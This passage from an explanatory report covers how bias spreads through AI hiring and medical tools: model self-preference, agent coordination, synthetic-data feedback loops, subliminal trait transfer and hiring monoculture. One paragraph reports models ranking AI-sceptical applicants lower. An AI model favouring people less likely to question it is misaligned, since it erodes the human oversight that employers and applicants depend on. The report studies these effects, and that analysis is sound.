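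To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each pool, five candidates appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with the model's, and competed for four interviews. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

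Much of this advantage may come from using any capable model, not the same one as the employer. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, the results were weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Simple countermeasures also reduce the preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, though GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%.

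The effect looks much smaller when the model scores a whole application. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 500 applications and nine of them score the results from 1 to 10. With the CV included, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on their CVs alone. The choice of writing tool could still decide close cases. In the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place ahead of weaker ones. Letters from two small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so applicants who can't pay for a better tool may lose out.

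Pagan and colleagues attribute these preferences mainly to ordinary features of style, such as readability and similarity to the wording of the job advertisement. A model may therefore favour its own letters because they are written in the style it prefers, without recognising them as its own.

If applicants respond by adopting the favoured style, the pressure on everyone else to adopt it grows, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 interviews, and the style makes an applicant 1.4 times as likely to get one. If ten people use it, each has a 27% chance and the others have 19%. If ninety use it, they have 21% each, barely better than the 20% they would have had if nobody did, and the ten who still write in their own way have only 15%.

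The evidence for this sequence is incomplete. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey in which most job seekers said they used AI for their applications, and research in which feedback from language models made applications more alike. But applicants seldom know which model an employer uses, so they can't easily choose the same one. The last step, in which one model's style becomes the norm and keeps other styles out, is a prediction, and Xu and colleagues say only that it could happen over repeated rounds of hiring.

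*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) varied the attitude to AI in otherwise matching résumés. Most models ranked the sceptical version below the others, although it was professionally written and stressed verification and human oversight. A company that screened with such a model could gradually fill up with people less inclined to question it, and applicants may also learn to hide their opinions of AI.

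### Bias among interacting agents

A bias can also emerge when several models respond to each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent's memory held only its own recent rounds, but the population settled on one name. Populations settled on some names far more often than chance would predict. This happened even when a single agent with no history showed no preference between the names, so auditing agents one at a time would not have found the bias.

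Choosing a name in a coordination game is very different from making a decision about a person, and other claims about groups of agents have not held up well. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) cites a systematic audit in which most reported collective effects vanished or reversed under proper controls. Chen's own experiments show how that can happen. Earlier studies found that agents in arbitrarily named teams favoured teammates when dividing points, but those agents could not keep any points themselves. When agents could keep points, the effect of the team name alone fell from a median of about 6 points out of 10 to about 2.

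After ten rounds in which agents could see how the teams treated each other, 11 of 15 OpenAI models gave teammates about 3.5 to 8 points more than they had based on the team name alone. They also favoured strangers with the same team name. When Chen scripted the history so that agents saw their own team favouring the other side, the bias reversed in all 15 models. The agents were copying the recorded behaviour, so a past pattern of decisions could spread to people who had no part in it.

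The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were more even-handed and almost always split the points equally after live rounds. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history of two hostile teams. A model that doesn't create a biased record may still follow one it is given, such as an employer's old files.

When language model agents work together, their arrangement affects how much a biased answer changes later decisions. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced one or more agents' answers with biased ones in networks that predicted people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. Later decisions changed most when the agents worked in sequence, each seeing the previous agent's answer, and less when every agent saw all the others' answers. Some models adopted the injected bias, while others became erratic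 or moved away from it. A hiring system that passes an application from one model to the next also works in sequence.

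## How does a bias pass from one model to the next?

While a model's weights stay fixed, rewriting the prompt or deleting a bad memory file can remove a bias that came from earlier decisions. The bias is harder to remove once a developer trains a new model on the old one's outputs, because it then enters the new model's weights. Researchers call such outputs, whether text, images or labels, synthetic data.

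### Four routes into training data

The web is the largest source of text for training language models, and models now write a good part of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages saved between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. It was only 11.6% among the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union, so a developer who favours such sites will collect less AI text than one who takes everything.

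Bias can also pass through stored decisions. Suppose the graduate scheme stops pasting recruits' files into the prompt and instead fine-tunes a model on ten years of marked applications. If an earlier model gave some of those marks, the new model learns the earlier model's penalty for career breaks as part of the correct answer.

A model can also pass on a bias by grading. In post-training, developers often use a model instead of human raters to score the new model's answers, and the new model learns to produce whatever the grader prefers. The grader could prefer its own writing style, as models often did in the résumé experiments.

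Finally, in distillation, a developer deliberately trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is meant to copy the teacher, so it may well copy some of the teacher's biases too. All of the student's fine-tuning examples may come from the teacher, whereas people still write most of the text used to train a model on the web.

### A simple recursion

The following recursion illustrates why this share matters. It is not a measured law.

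next bias = (1 − s) × human bias + s × g × current bias

Here s is the share of training data that the previous model made, and g is the factor by which each model exaggerates the bias it passes on. Suppose human data alone would produce a penalty of 5 points for career breaks, and g is 1.2. If s is 0.5, the penalty rises to 5.5 points, then 5.8, and settles at 6.25. If s is 0.8, it rises slowly towards 25 points, reaching about 12 after ten rounds of training.

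The bias settles at (1 − s) × human bias / (1 − s × g), where s is the share of the training data made by models and g is the factor by which each model amplifies the bias in its data. Once s × g reaches 1, the bias grows without limit. If g is 1.2, this happens when models make about 83% of the data. In a real hiring system, the bias would stop growing when the model rejected everyone with a career break.

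If g is 1, the penalty stays at 5 points for any s below 1, because a model that copies its data faithfully adds no bias. If developers reduce the bias in each round, so that g is 0.8, the penalty would fall to about 4.2 points with half synthetic data. If s were 0.24, the share of web pages with AI text, a g of 1.2 would raise the penalty only to 5.3 points. But that share is a poor estimate of s, because developers select their data and many of those pages also contain human writing.

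### Do models exaggerate what they learn?

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gave an early explanation of why g might exceed 1. Suppose two thirds of the female healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions will call two thirds of them nurses, so its labels don't make the next dataset more biased.

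A hiring system with a cut-off behaves like the first model. If it predicts that 40% of people with career breaks will do well but can't identify which ones, it may reject everyone with a career break. The next model then learns from a record in which all of those applicants were rejected.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on photos of everyday activities. They started with 20,000 photos labelled by people and added 5,000 per round, with the current model labelling either half or 80% of the new ones. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when models labelled half of the new photos and 97% when they labelled 80%. In activities dominated by men, the labels shifted towards men. Most of the exaggeration came from the first round of training, before any model-labelled photos were added.

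The effect was much smaller when the model labelled images accurately. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of dogs in an accurate model's labels rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The result for GPT-2, an early language model, depended on the method of choosing words. When the model sampled them at random, the number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Toxic language did not increase under either method.

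Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the increase in bias that is more reassuring than the recursion. They assumed that each round of training adds at most a fixed number of points, δ, to the bias in its data, and that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. The total increase then never exceeds δ / (1 − s), where s is the share of new data that the model makes. This limit is 2δ when s is 50% and 5δ when s is 80%, so it is only useful if δ is small. In the photo experiment, δ was about 20 points, which gives limits of 40 and 100 points, but an increase of 30 points would already have meant labelling everyone as female.

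Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer and very small language model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote its own version of each biography by continuing from the original's opening words, so about half of the text was synthetic. The researchers trained it on these versions, had it write another set, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they showed it real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, averaged in a way that gives large gaps more weight.

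The gap rose from 13.2 points to 19.4. The model started out 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female ones and ended up 43 points less accurate. When training continued on the human biographies alone, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the original model reduced the final gap only a little, to 17.9 points.

In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 points after two rounds, then fell to 13.5. But by then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, so the gap may have narrowed because the model had become less capable. The results are also noisy. For people who work as fashion models, the gap in the main version swung from 21 points against men to 24 points against women in a single round. On one standard test of gender stereotypes, the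 final model did slightly better than the first.

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further and argue that each new model embodies biases more deeply than the last, partly because people adopt the biases of the models they work with. But their commentary doesn't measure this effect, and not all released models fit the claim. Gao and colleagues, for example, found no clear preference for white names in newer models. Developers change many other things between versions, and these changes can outweigh the biases a model inherits.

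### How rare cases disappear

Repeatedly training models on earlier models' output can also harm people whose circumstances are unusual, even if no model is biased against them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained indiscriminately on such output lose the rare cases in the original data, which is part of what researchers call model collapse.

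When a model learns from another model's output, rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 3 of 1,000 applications come from people who changed career after a long illness. A model that has learned this proportion perfectly and generates 1,000 new applications has a 5% chance of producing none from such people. If the original 1,000 included only one, the chance is 37%. If none appear, a model that learns only from the new applications has no way to bring them back. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text, so a word that is ten times rarer disappears about ten times sooner.

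Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, used chains of image models to study how training on another model's output affects groups of people. In one setup, each model learned from labels its predecessor had assigned. Accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. In another setup, each model learned from images its predecessor had generated. In the test with celebrity photos, the minority group eventually vanished from the output. The decline was much slower when real images made up half of each training set.

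It was hard to predict which images would come to dominate. In a chain trained on handwritten digits, the output drifted towards something like an 8, and the category that included 8 became dominant. A bias that emerges this way may be unrelated to past prejudice.

Wyllie and colleagues also found that a developer could easily miss the decline. When they compared each model with its predecessor, accuracy was close to 100% and the fairness scores were nearly perfect, because each model had learned to repeat the previous one's mistakes. An employer that approved a new screening model because it agreed with the old one could miss a decline in the same way.

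### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Deleting every biased statement from synthetic data may not stop a bias from passing to a model trained on that data. In *Subliminal learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student, which came from the same base model as the teacher, often named that animal as its favourite afterwards.

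Researchers then disagreed about how robust the effect was. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and largely disappeared when the standing instructions in the student's prompt differed between training and testing.

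Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that how strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends on the training settings and the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully retrained student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible add-on. With 500,000 sequences, the fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. The same data can therefore be almost harmless under one training method but not another, and a developer may choose between the methods on cost alone.

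Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student models share a base model, as they would if an employer fine-tuned a model on marks the same model gave in earlier years.

Most of these experiments involve trivial preferences. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to decisions about people. It found that preferences about faces can pass between models that process both images and text, again through an unrelated task with numbers. But the researchers deliberately gave the teacher model its preference. It is still unclear whether a weaker, unintended bias, such as a small penalty for career breaks, would pass on in the same way.

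### How much do human data and filtering help?

In some of these experiments, each round of synthetic data replaced the previous data. Developers can instead keep the human data and add synthetic data to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is model collapse inevitable?* that this can prevent collapse, and *Technohybridism* (2026) presents their result alongside Shumailov and colleagues' finding. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that many studies have found that the errors then stay within a limit.

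Suppose a developer starts with human data that has a bias of 5 points, each model amplifies the bias in its training data by the same factor of 1.2, and each round produces a synthetic dataset as large as the original. If each dataset replaces the last, the bias in the data reaches 31 points after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all the data, the bias reaches about 7.4 points. Keeping the data prevents most of the growth in this example, but it doesn't remove the original 5 points. Taori and Hashimoto's photo experiment also kept all of its earlier data, and the gender bias still grew.

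*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it otherwise would. This is consistent with the other results, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Developers also filter and correct synthetic data. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists detectors that help select more human-like text and checks that remove wrong answers. Developers can also watermark a model's output so that they can recognise it later. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers were watermarking machine translations before 2022 because they worried about training their system on its own output.

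*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the main remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct labels. A developer can check synthetic answers to maths problems and filter out the wrong ones, but can't identify most wrongful rejections this way, because there is usually no record of how a rejected person would have done (the "selective labels" problem).

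### Do real decisions enter training sets?

The experiments on repeated training used photos, biographies, number lists and similar research data. None followed a real employer's or agency's decisions into a later model, and there is very little public evidence on whether such decisions end up in training data. Many developers don't say what their models were trained on. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that outsiders without access to the training data did nearly all the research on bias they review.

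Bias seems more likely to pass between models through a company's own records than through web pages. Job applications and benefit files are mostly private, so a developer who collects web pages should find few of them. A company that sells recruitment software may hold a large archive of past decisions, and has an obvious reason to train its next model on them. If the archive doesn't record whether a person or a model made each decision, the company can't work out s for its own data.

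## What changes when many institutions rely on similar models?

A company that sells recruitment software usually has many customers, and employers who write their own prompts often send them to the same few language models. When many institutions rely on the same or similar models, their errors coincide. Researchers call this monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop.

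Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they all use a tool that gives a person the same answer everywhere, the chance is one in two. If only seven share the tool and the other three decide independently, the chance falls to 0.5⁴, or one in 16.

Systemic exclusion is rejection by all or nearly all the decision-makers a person applies to. The graduate scheme applicant who lost her place to a five-point penalty for her career break could still try other companies. But if they use the same model in the same way, each of them will apply the same penalty.

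*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

### A better tool that leaves every firm worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an accurate hiring tool doesn't always get employers better recruits. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a tool that gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

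In an invented example, one candidate is outstanding and two are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The tool ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is more accurate. The table shows how often each firm hires her.

| Who uses the tool | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
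|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Firm 1 only | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both firms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm gains by adopting the tool, whatever its rival does. If Firm 1 adopts it first, its chance of hiring the candidate rises from 41.25% to 47.5%. Firm 2 can then raise its own chance from 38% to 40% by following. But each firm now has a 40% chance, down from 41.25% when neither used the tool. With two separate recruiters, the second may notice the candidate after the first has passed her over, so both miss her only 17.5% of the time. When both firms use the tool, a single bad ranking makes both of them miss her, which happens 20% of the time.

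The theorem depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival is a worse judge. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors but not in all of them, and in one such model sharing a tool makes no difference. If the tool is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms can gain from using it.

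The losses in the worked cases are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the recruits falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Still, Kleinberg and Raghavan undermine a common defence of shared tools, that better decisions overall justify the harm to the people the tools exclude.

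### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Employers could escape monoculture by buying different models, provided those models judged people differently. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems built from shared components tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected by chance. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail the same 1% by chance. If both actually fail 3%, the measure is 3.

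In tests on three datasets, including US census records, models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. Both groups of models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the overlap in failures. In the census tests, this overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups.

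Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs, models adapted from a shared foundation model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch. Failures overlapped most when developers left the foundation model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final part.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models from different companies. Employers who each buy the best model available may therefore get similar mistakes even if they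 buy from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, so the 20% isn't a count of wrongful exclusions.

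### Ten models before and after post-training

Models may agree partly because they are trained in similar ways. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral, before and after post-training.

The researchers used statistics from real job advertisements and career profiles to generate ten hiring decisions for each of 76 occupations, mostly graduate jobs. Each prompt briefly described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model had to pick one for an interview. The researchers created eight versions of one candidate by varying the race and gender suggested by the name (Black or white, man or woman) and the age implied by the graduation date (up to 35 or at least 45). They ran each version 20 times, ten with that candidate listed first and ten with the other first. Each model made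 121,600 choices before post-training and the same number after it.

Bone and colleagues counted a model as rejecting a candidate if it picked them in fewer than half of the 20 runs. They called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models rejected them. If each model independently rejected half the candidates, about 1% would be systemically excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

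The models could be agreeing because they share a bias or because they rate the same candidates as better qualified. Bone and colleagues measured these separately. For shared bias, they measured how much each model's choices changed when a candidate was no longer a young white man, then checked whether the changes were similar across models. For agreement on qualifications, they averaged each model's results over all eight versions of a candidate, which removes differences due to race, gender and age, and checked whether the models chose the same candidates more often. For example, if a model picks a candidate 70% of the time when the candidate is young and 60% when the candidate is older, the first measure uses the ten-point drop and the second uses the 65% average.

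Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.09 for bias and by 0.38 for merit, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After post-training, candidates' job titles, degrees and skills explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%, while the share explained by race, gender and age barely changed.

The exclusion rates also suggest that shared judgement of merit caused most of the overall rise. Before post-training, the rates for the eight demographic groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%. Afterwards they ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, so even the least excluded group had a higher rate than the most excluded group had before. A bias against older people can't explain why exclusion also rose so much among younger people.

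Bias does explain the differences between the groups, since each group contained the same candidates with different names and dates. After post-training, exclusion averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to pick older candidates, and eight of the ten model families shifted in this direction. The average shifts for race and gender were smaller and were due in large part to one or two models.

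For one family, Olmo, the researchers could also test versions from intermediate stages of training. The age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The same step brought the largest improvement in matching candidates' skills to jobs. If other families follow this pattern, a developer who skips the step to avoid the added bias would also lose much of the model's usefulness.

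The second measure may capture more than merit. Nobody knows which of these synthetic candidates would have done the job well, so it includes every shared preference unrelated to race, gender or age. If all ten models overrated graduates of the same universities, that would count as agreement about merit, as would a shared penalty for career breaks if the profiles had included any.

The base models are also an odd point of comparison. Several of them chose almost at random, and random choices rarely exclude the same person nine times out of ten. An employer would be unlikely to use such a model for screening. The rise from 5.6% to 17.3% therefore measures how much post-training increases agreement between models, and is only weak evidence of how employers' decisions have changed over time.

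The profiles were only a few lines long, and every model received the same prompt, whereas employers write their own. The models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Because each prompt forced a choice between two people, a "rejected" candidate had lost to only one rival, who may have been better. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one candidate at a time, the groups' exclusion rates were all below 1% before post-training and between 47% and 55% after. Older candidates again had the higher rates. The direction of the result seems robust, but its size depends heavily on how an employer uses the model.

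### What one vendor's records show

Hiring records that follow applicants from one employer to the next are rare. For their 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained some from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play short online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The scoring models were not language models, but the records show what can happen when many employers use one supplier.

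Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the software. If the software had declined to recommend the average share of applicants, 41.8%, for every position, and the results had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumptions. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The software only made recommendations, but the researchers consider rejection very likely for anyone it did not recommend.

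Part of the overlap came from shared data. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than chance would predict. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. The comparison is weak, however, because the earlier experiment deliberately used applicants who were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate recruiters would often reject the same ones. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of ability, so it is unclear how much of the excess came from monoculture.

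The researchers also scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Pooling the results of many employers also hid racial gaps. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This passes the usual US test, under which a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, who sent 26% of their applications to those positions.

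### Fewer chances, but the same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that what matters most is who ends up with a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves down the list. Separate rankings don't guarantee anyone a job either, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second will go unhired if each firm has a different favourite.

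Simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, support part of this argument. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who got offers tended to get several, so those who were hired ended up at firms they liked better. The firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their tendency to agree with one another. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This reduces the advantage of people with time to apply widely, but someone the model underrates also gains less by applying to more firms.

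The objection is persuasive where the number of places is fixed. It doesn't carry over to welfare claims, because an agency has no quota of claimants to fill. If several agencies shared a model that wrongly refused one type of claim, they would have no vacancies forcing them to reconsider the people they had refused. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a penalty shared by all firms can keep shifting unemployment onto the same group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate systems can do this too, and that a bias in one shared ranking may be easier to find and remove.

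### Losing the employer who disagrees

Monoculture can also entrench a bias by cutting off the evidence against it. In the earlier example, an employer had a 15% chance of wrongly writing off group B, the people with career breaks, after its first ten hires from the group. If ten employers each judge by their own first ten hires, one or two will probably stop hiring from B, but the chance that all ten will is about six in a billion. The others keep hiring from B, and their recruits' results show that the group is good.

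If all ten employers instead follow one system that learned from a single set of ten hires, there is a 15% chance that they all stop together, and then no employer makes the hires that could reveal the error. A system that learned from all 100 hires would be wrong only about 1% of the time, but all ten employers would still share its mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan, who reject most objections to monoculture, consider this lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling one. They proved that if people always choose whatever has worked best so far, then over a long enough period society is more likely to be wrong about which of two options is better when everyone shares one record than when there are several separate records. The proof assumes that any number of people can choose the same option. In hiring, two firms can't hire the same person, so some have to try lower-ranked candidates. Separate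 systems still did better than a shared one in a simulation that included this competition, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. But a shared system that began with all the separate systems' information made better hires than both, which suggests that the danger comes mainly from sharing too narrow a body of evidence.

The simulation also assumed that every firm learns how every other firm's recruits perform. Real employers seldom publish this, so they may take years to learn that another employer has done well with recruits from group B, perhaps by seeing those recruits' later work histories. A vendor could share this information faster because it sees many employers' results. But if all its customers follow its scores, it will train its next model on records that contain no recent hires from B. None of these studies followed real employers long enough to observe a shared mistake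 becoming entrenched.

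## Can automated decisions hold back changes in norms and professional knowledge?

Some bad decisions follow rules that most people once accepted. Doctors revise treatments, and employers change their minds about what a gap in a CV means, but an automated system can keep applying the old rule. If that rule treats every group alike, an audit for bias could find nothing wrong, even though the profession has abandoned the rule.

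### The value-lock argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, called this risk "value-lock". They argued that social movements change norms partly by changing how people talk, so technology that depends on older text can keep older, less inclusive views in use. In one of their examples, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier incidents. A model trained before then would have learned from a less complete record of the same events.

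A model trained after norms change could still miss the change. Movements that the press ignores leave little text, and reporters tend to cover violent protests more than peaceful ones. Bender and colleagues also doubted that even large companies could afford to fully retrain their models often enough to keep up. Fine-tuning would cost less, but someone would have to find data that captured the new views.

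Weidinger and colleagues (2021) went further and warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that such models could slow social change. If many applications rely on a model that reflects one community at one moment, people may find it harder to change a norm or reclaim a word.

Testing whether models keep old norms in use is easier than testing whether they make those norms harder to replace.

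### How an old rule can survive

One reason is that training data can contain much more old text than new. Suppose recruiters published 500 web pages a year for twenty years advising employers to be wary of career breaks, then changed their minds and began publishing 500 a year that say the opposite. Two years later, a developer who collected all these pages would have 10,000 with the old advice and 1,000 with the new. The developer could make recent pages count for more in training, but would first have to know that the advice had changed. Once the model is trained, its weights stay fixed, so the imbalance remains until the next update.

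Automation also removes the people who might have ignored the rule. If 5 of a company's 50 recruiters ignore the old advice, they will hire some people with career breaks, and those recruits' performance may persuade the other 45 to do the same. The staff in Michigan who hesitated to call a mistake fraud were similar exceptions. A single system that rejects everyone with a career break allows no exceptions, so the old rule becomes entrenched.

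### Race in the kidney formula

Medicine is a good place to look for outdated rules because professional bodies date their recommendations. One well-documented case is the formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood.

In 1999, researchers published a version of the eGFR formula, which estimates kidney function, that gave Black patients a higher score than white patients with the same test results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces this to the unsupported idea that Black people have more muscle on average. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* explains that because a higher score means healthier kidneys, the adjustment could delay a Black patient's referral to a kidney specialist or transplant team. The 2009 version multiplied Black patients' scores by 1.159. If a hospital referred everyone with a score below 20, a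 white patient with a score of 18 would be referred, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test results would score almost 21 and would not be. A 2021 version of the formula removed race.

Two years later, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). Every model gave some answers based on discredited claims about race. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the kidney formula even when the question didn't mention race, and sometimes repeated the claim about muscle.

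In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models, which their developers have since replaced, would apply the old formula to patients rather than just recite it. They described 20,000 invented patients, asked each model to estimate their kidney function, and fitted a formula of the official type to the answers. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, compared with 15.9% in the discarded formula. Gemini 1.5 Pro's were only 0.8% higher. A hospital that relied on one of these models could therefore have brought back a race adjustment its own doctors had dropped, depending on which model it chose.

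Tests of pain treatment suggest that newer models have improved. In one study of trainee doctors, those who wrongly believed that Black and white people's bodies differ, for example in skin thickness, rated Black patients' pain lower. An early audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also treated groups differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 later models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons in its larger study showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

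The evidence was strongest for pain ratings, where any differences were too small to matter much. It was weaker for opioid decisions. A smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews also didn't ask about kidneys, so their results can't show whether newer models have dropped the kidney adjustment.

### Do models follow current guidelines?

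Race-based medicine was widely criticized, which gave developers a reason to correct it. Most changes in medical advice receive far less attention. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. The 2024 edition of a US guideline gave no explicit instruction on initial treatment for one group of patients, so a doctor might have ordered a scan and waited for the result. The 2025 edition added that patients whose cancer is invasive or progressing quickly may need radiotherapy or drugs straight away. A model that still followed the 2024 edition could delay their treatment. It could also support its advice with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which would make the mistake harder to spot.

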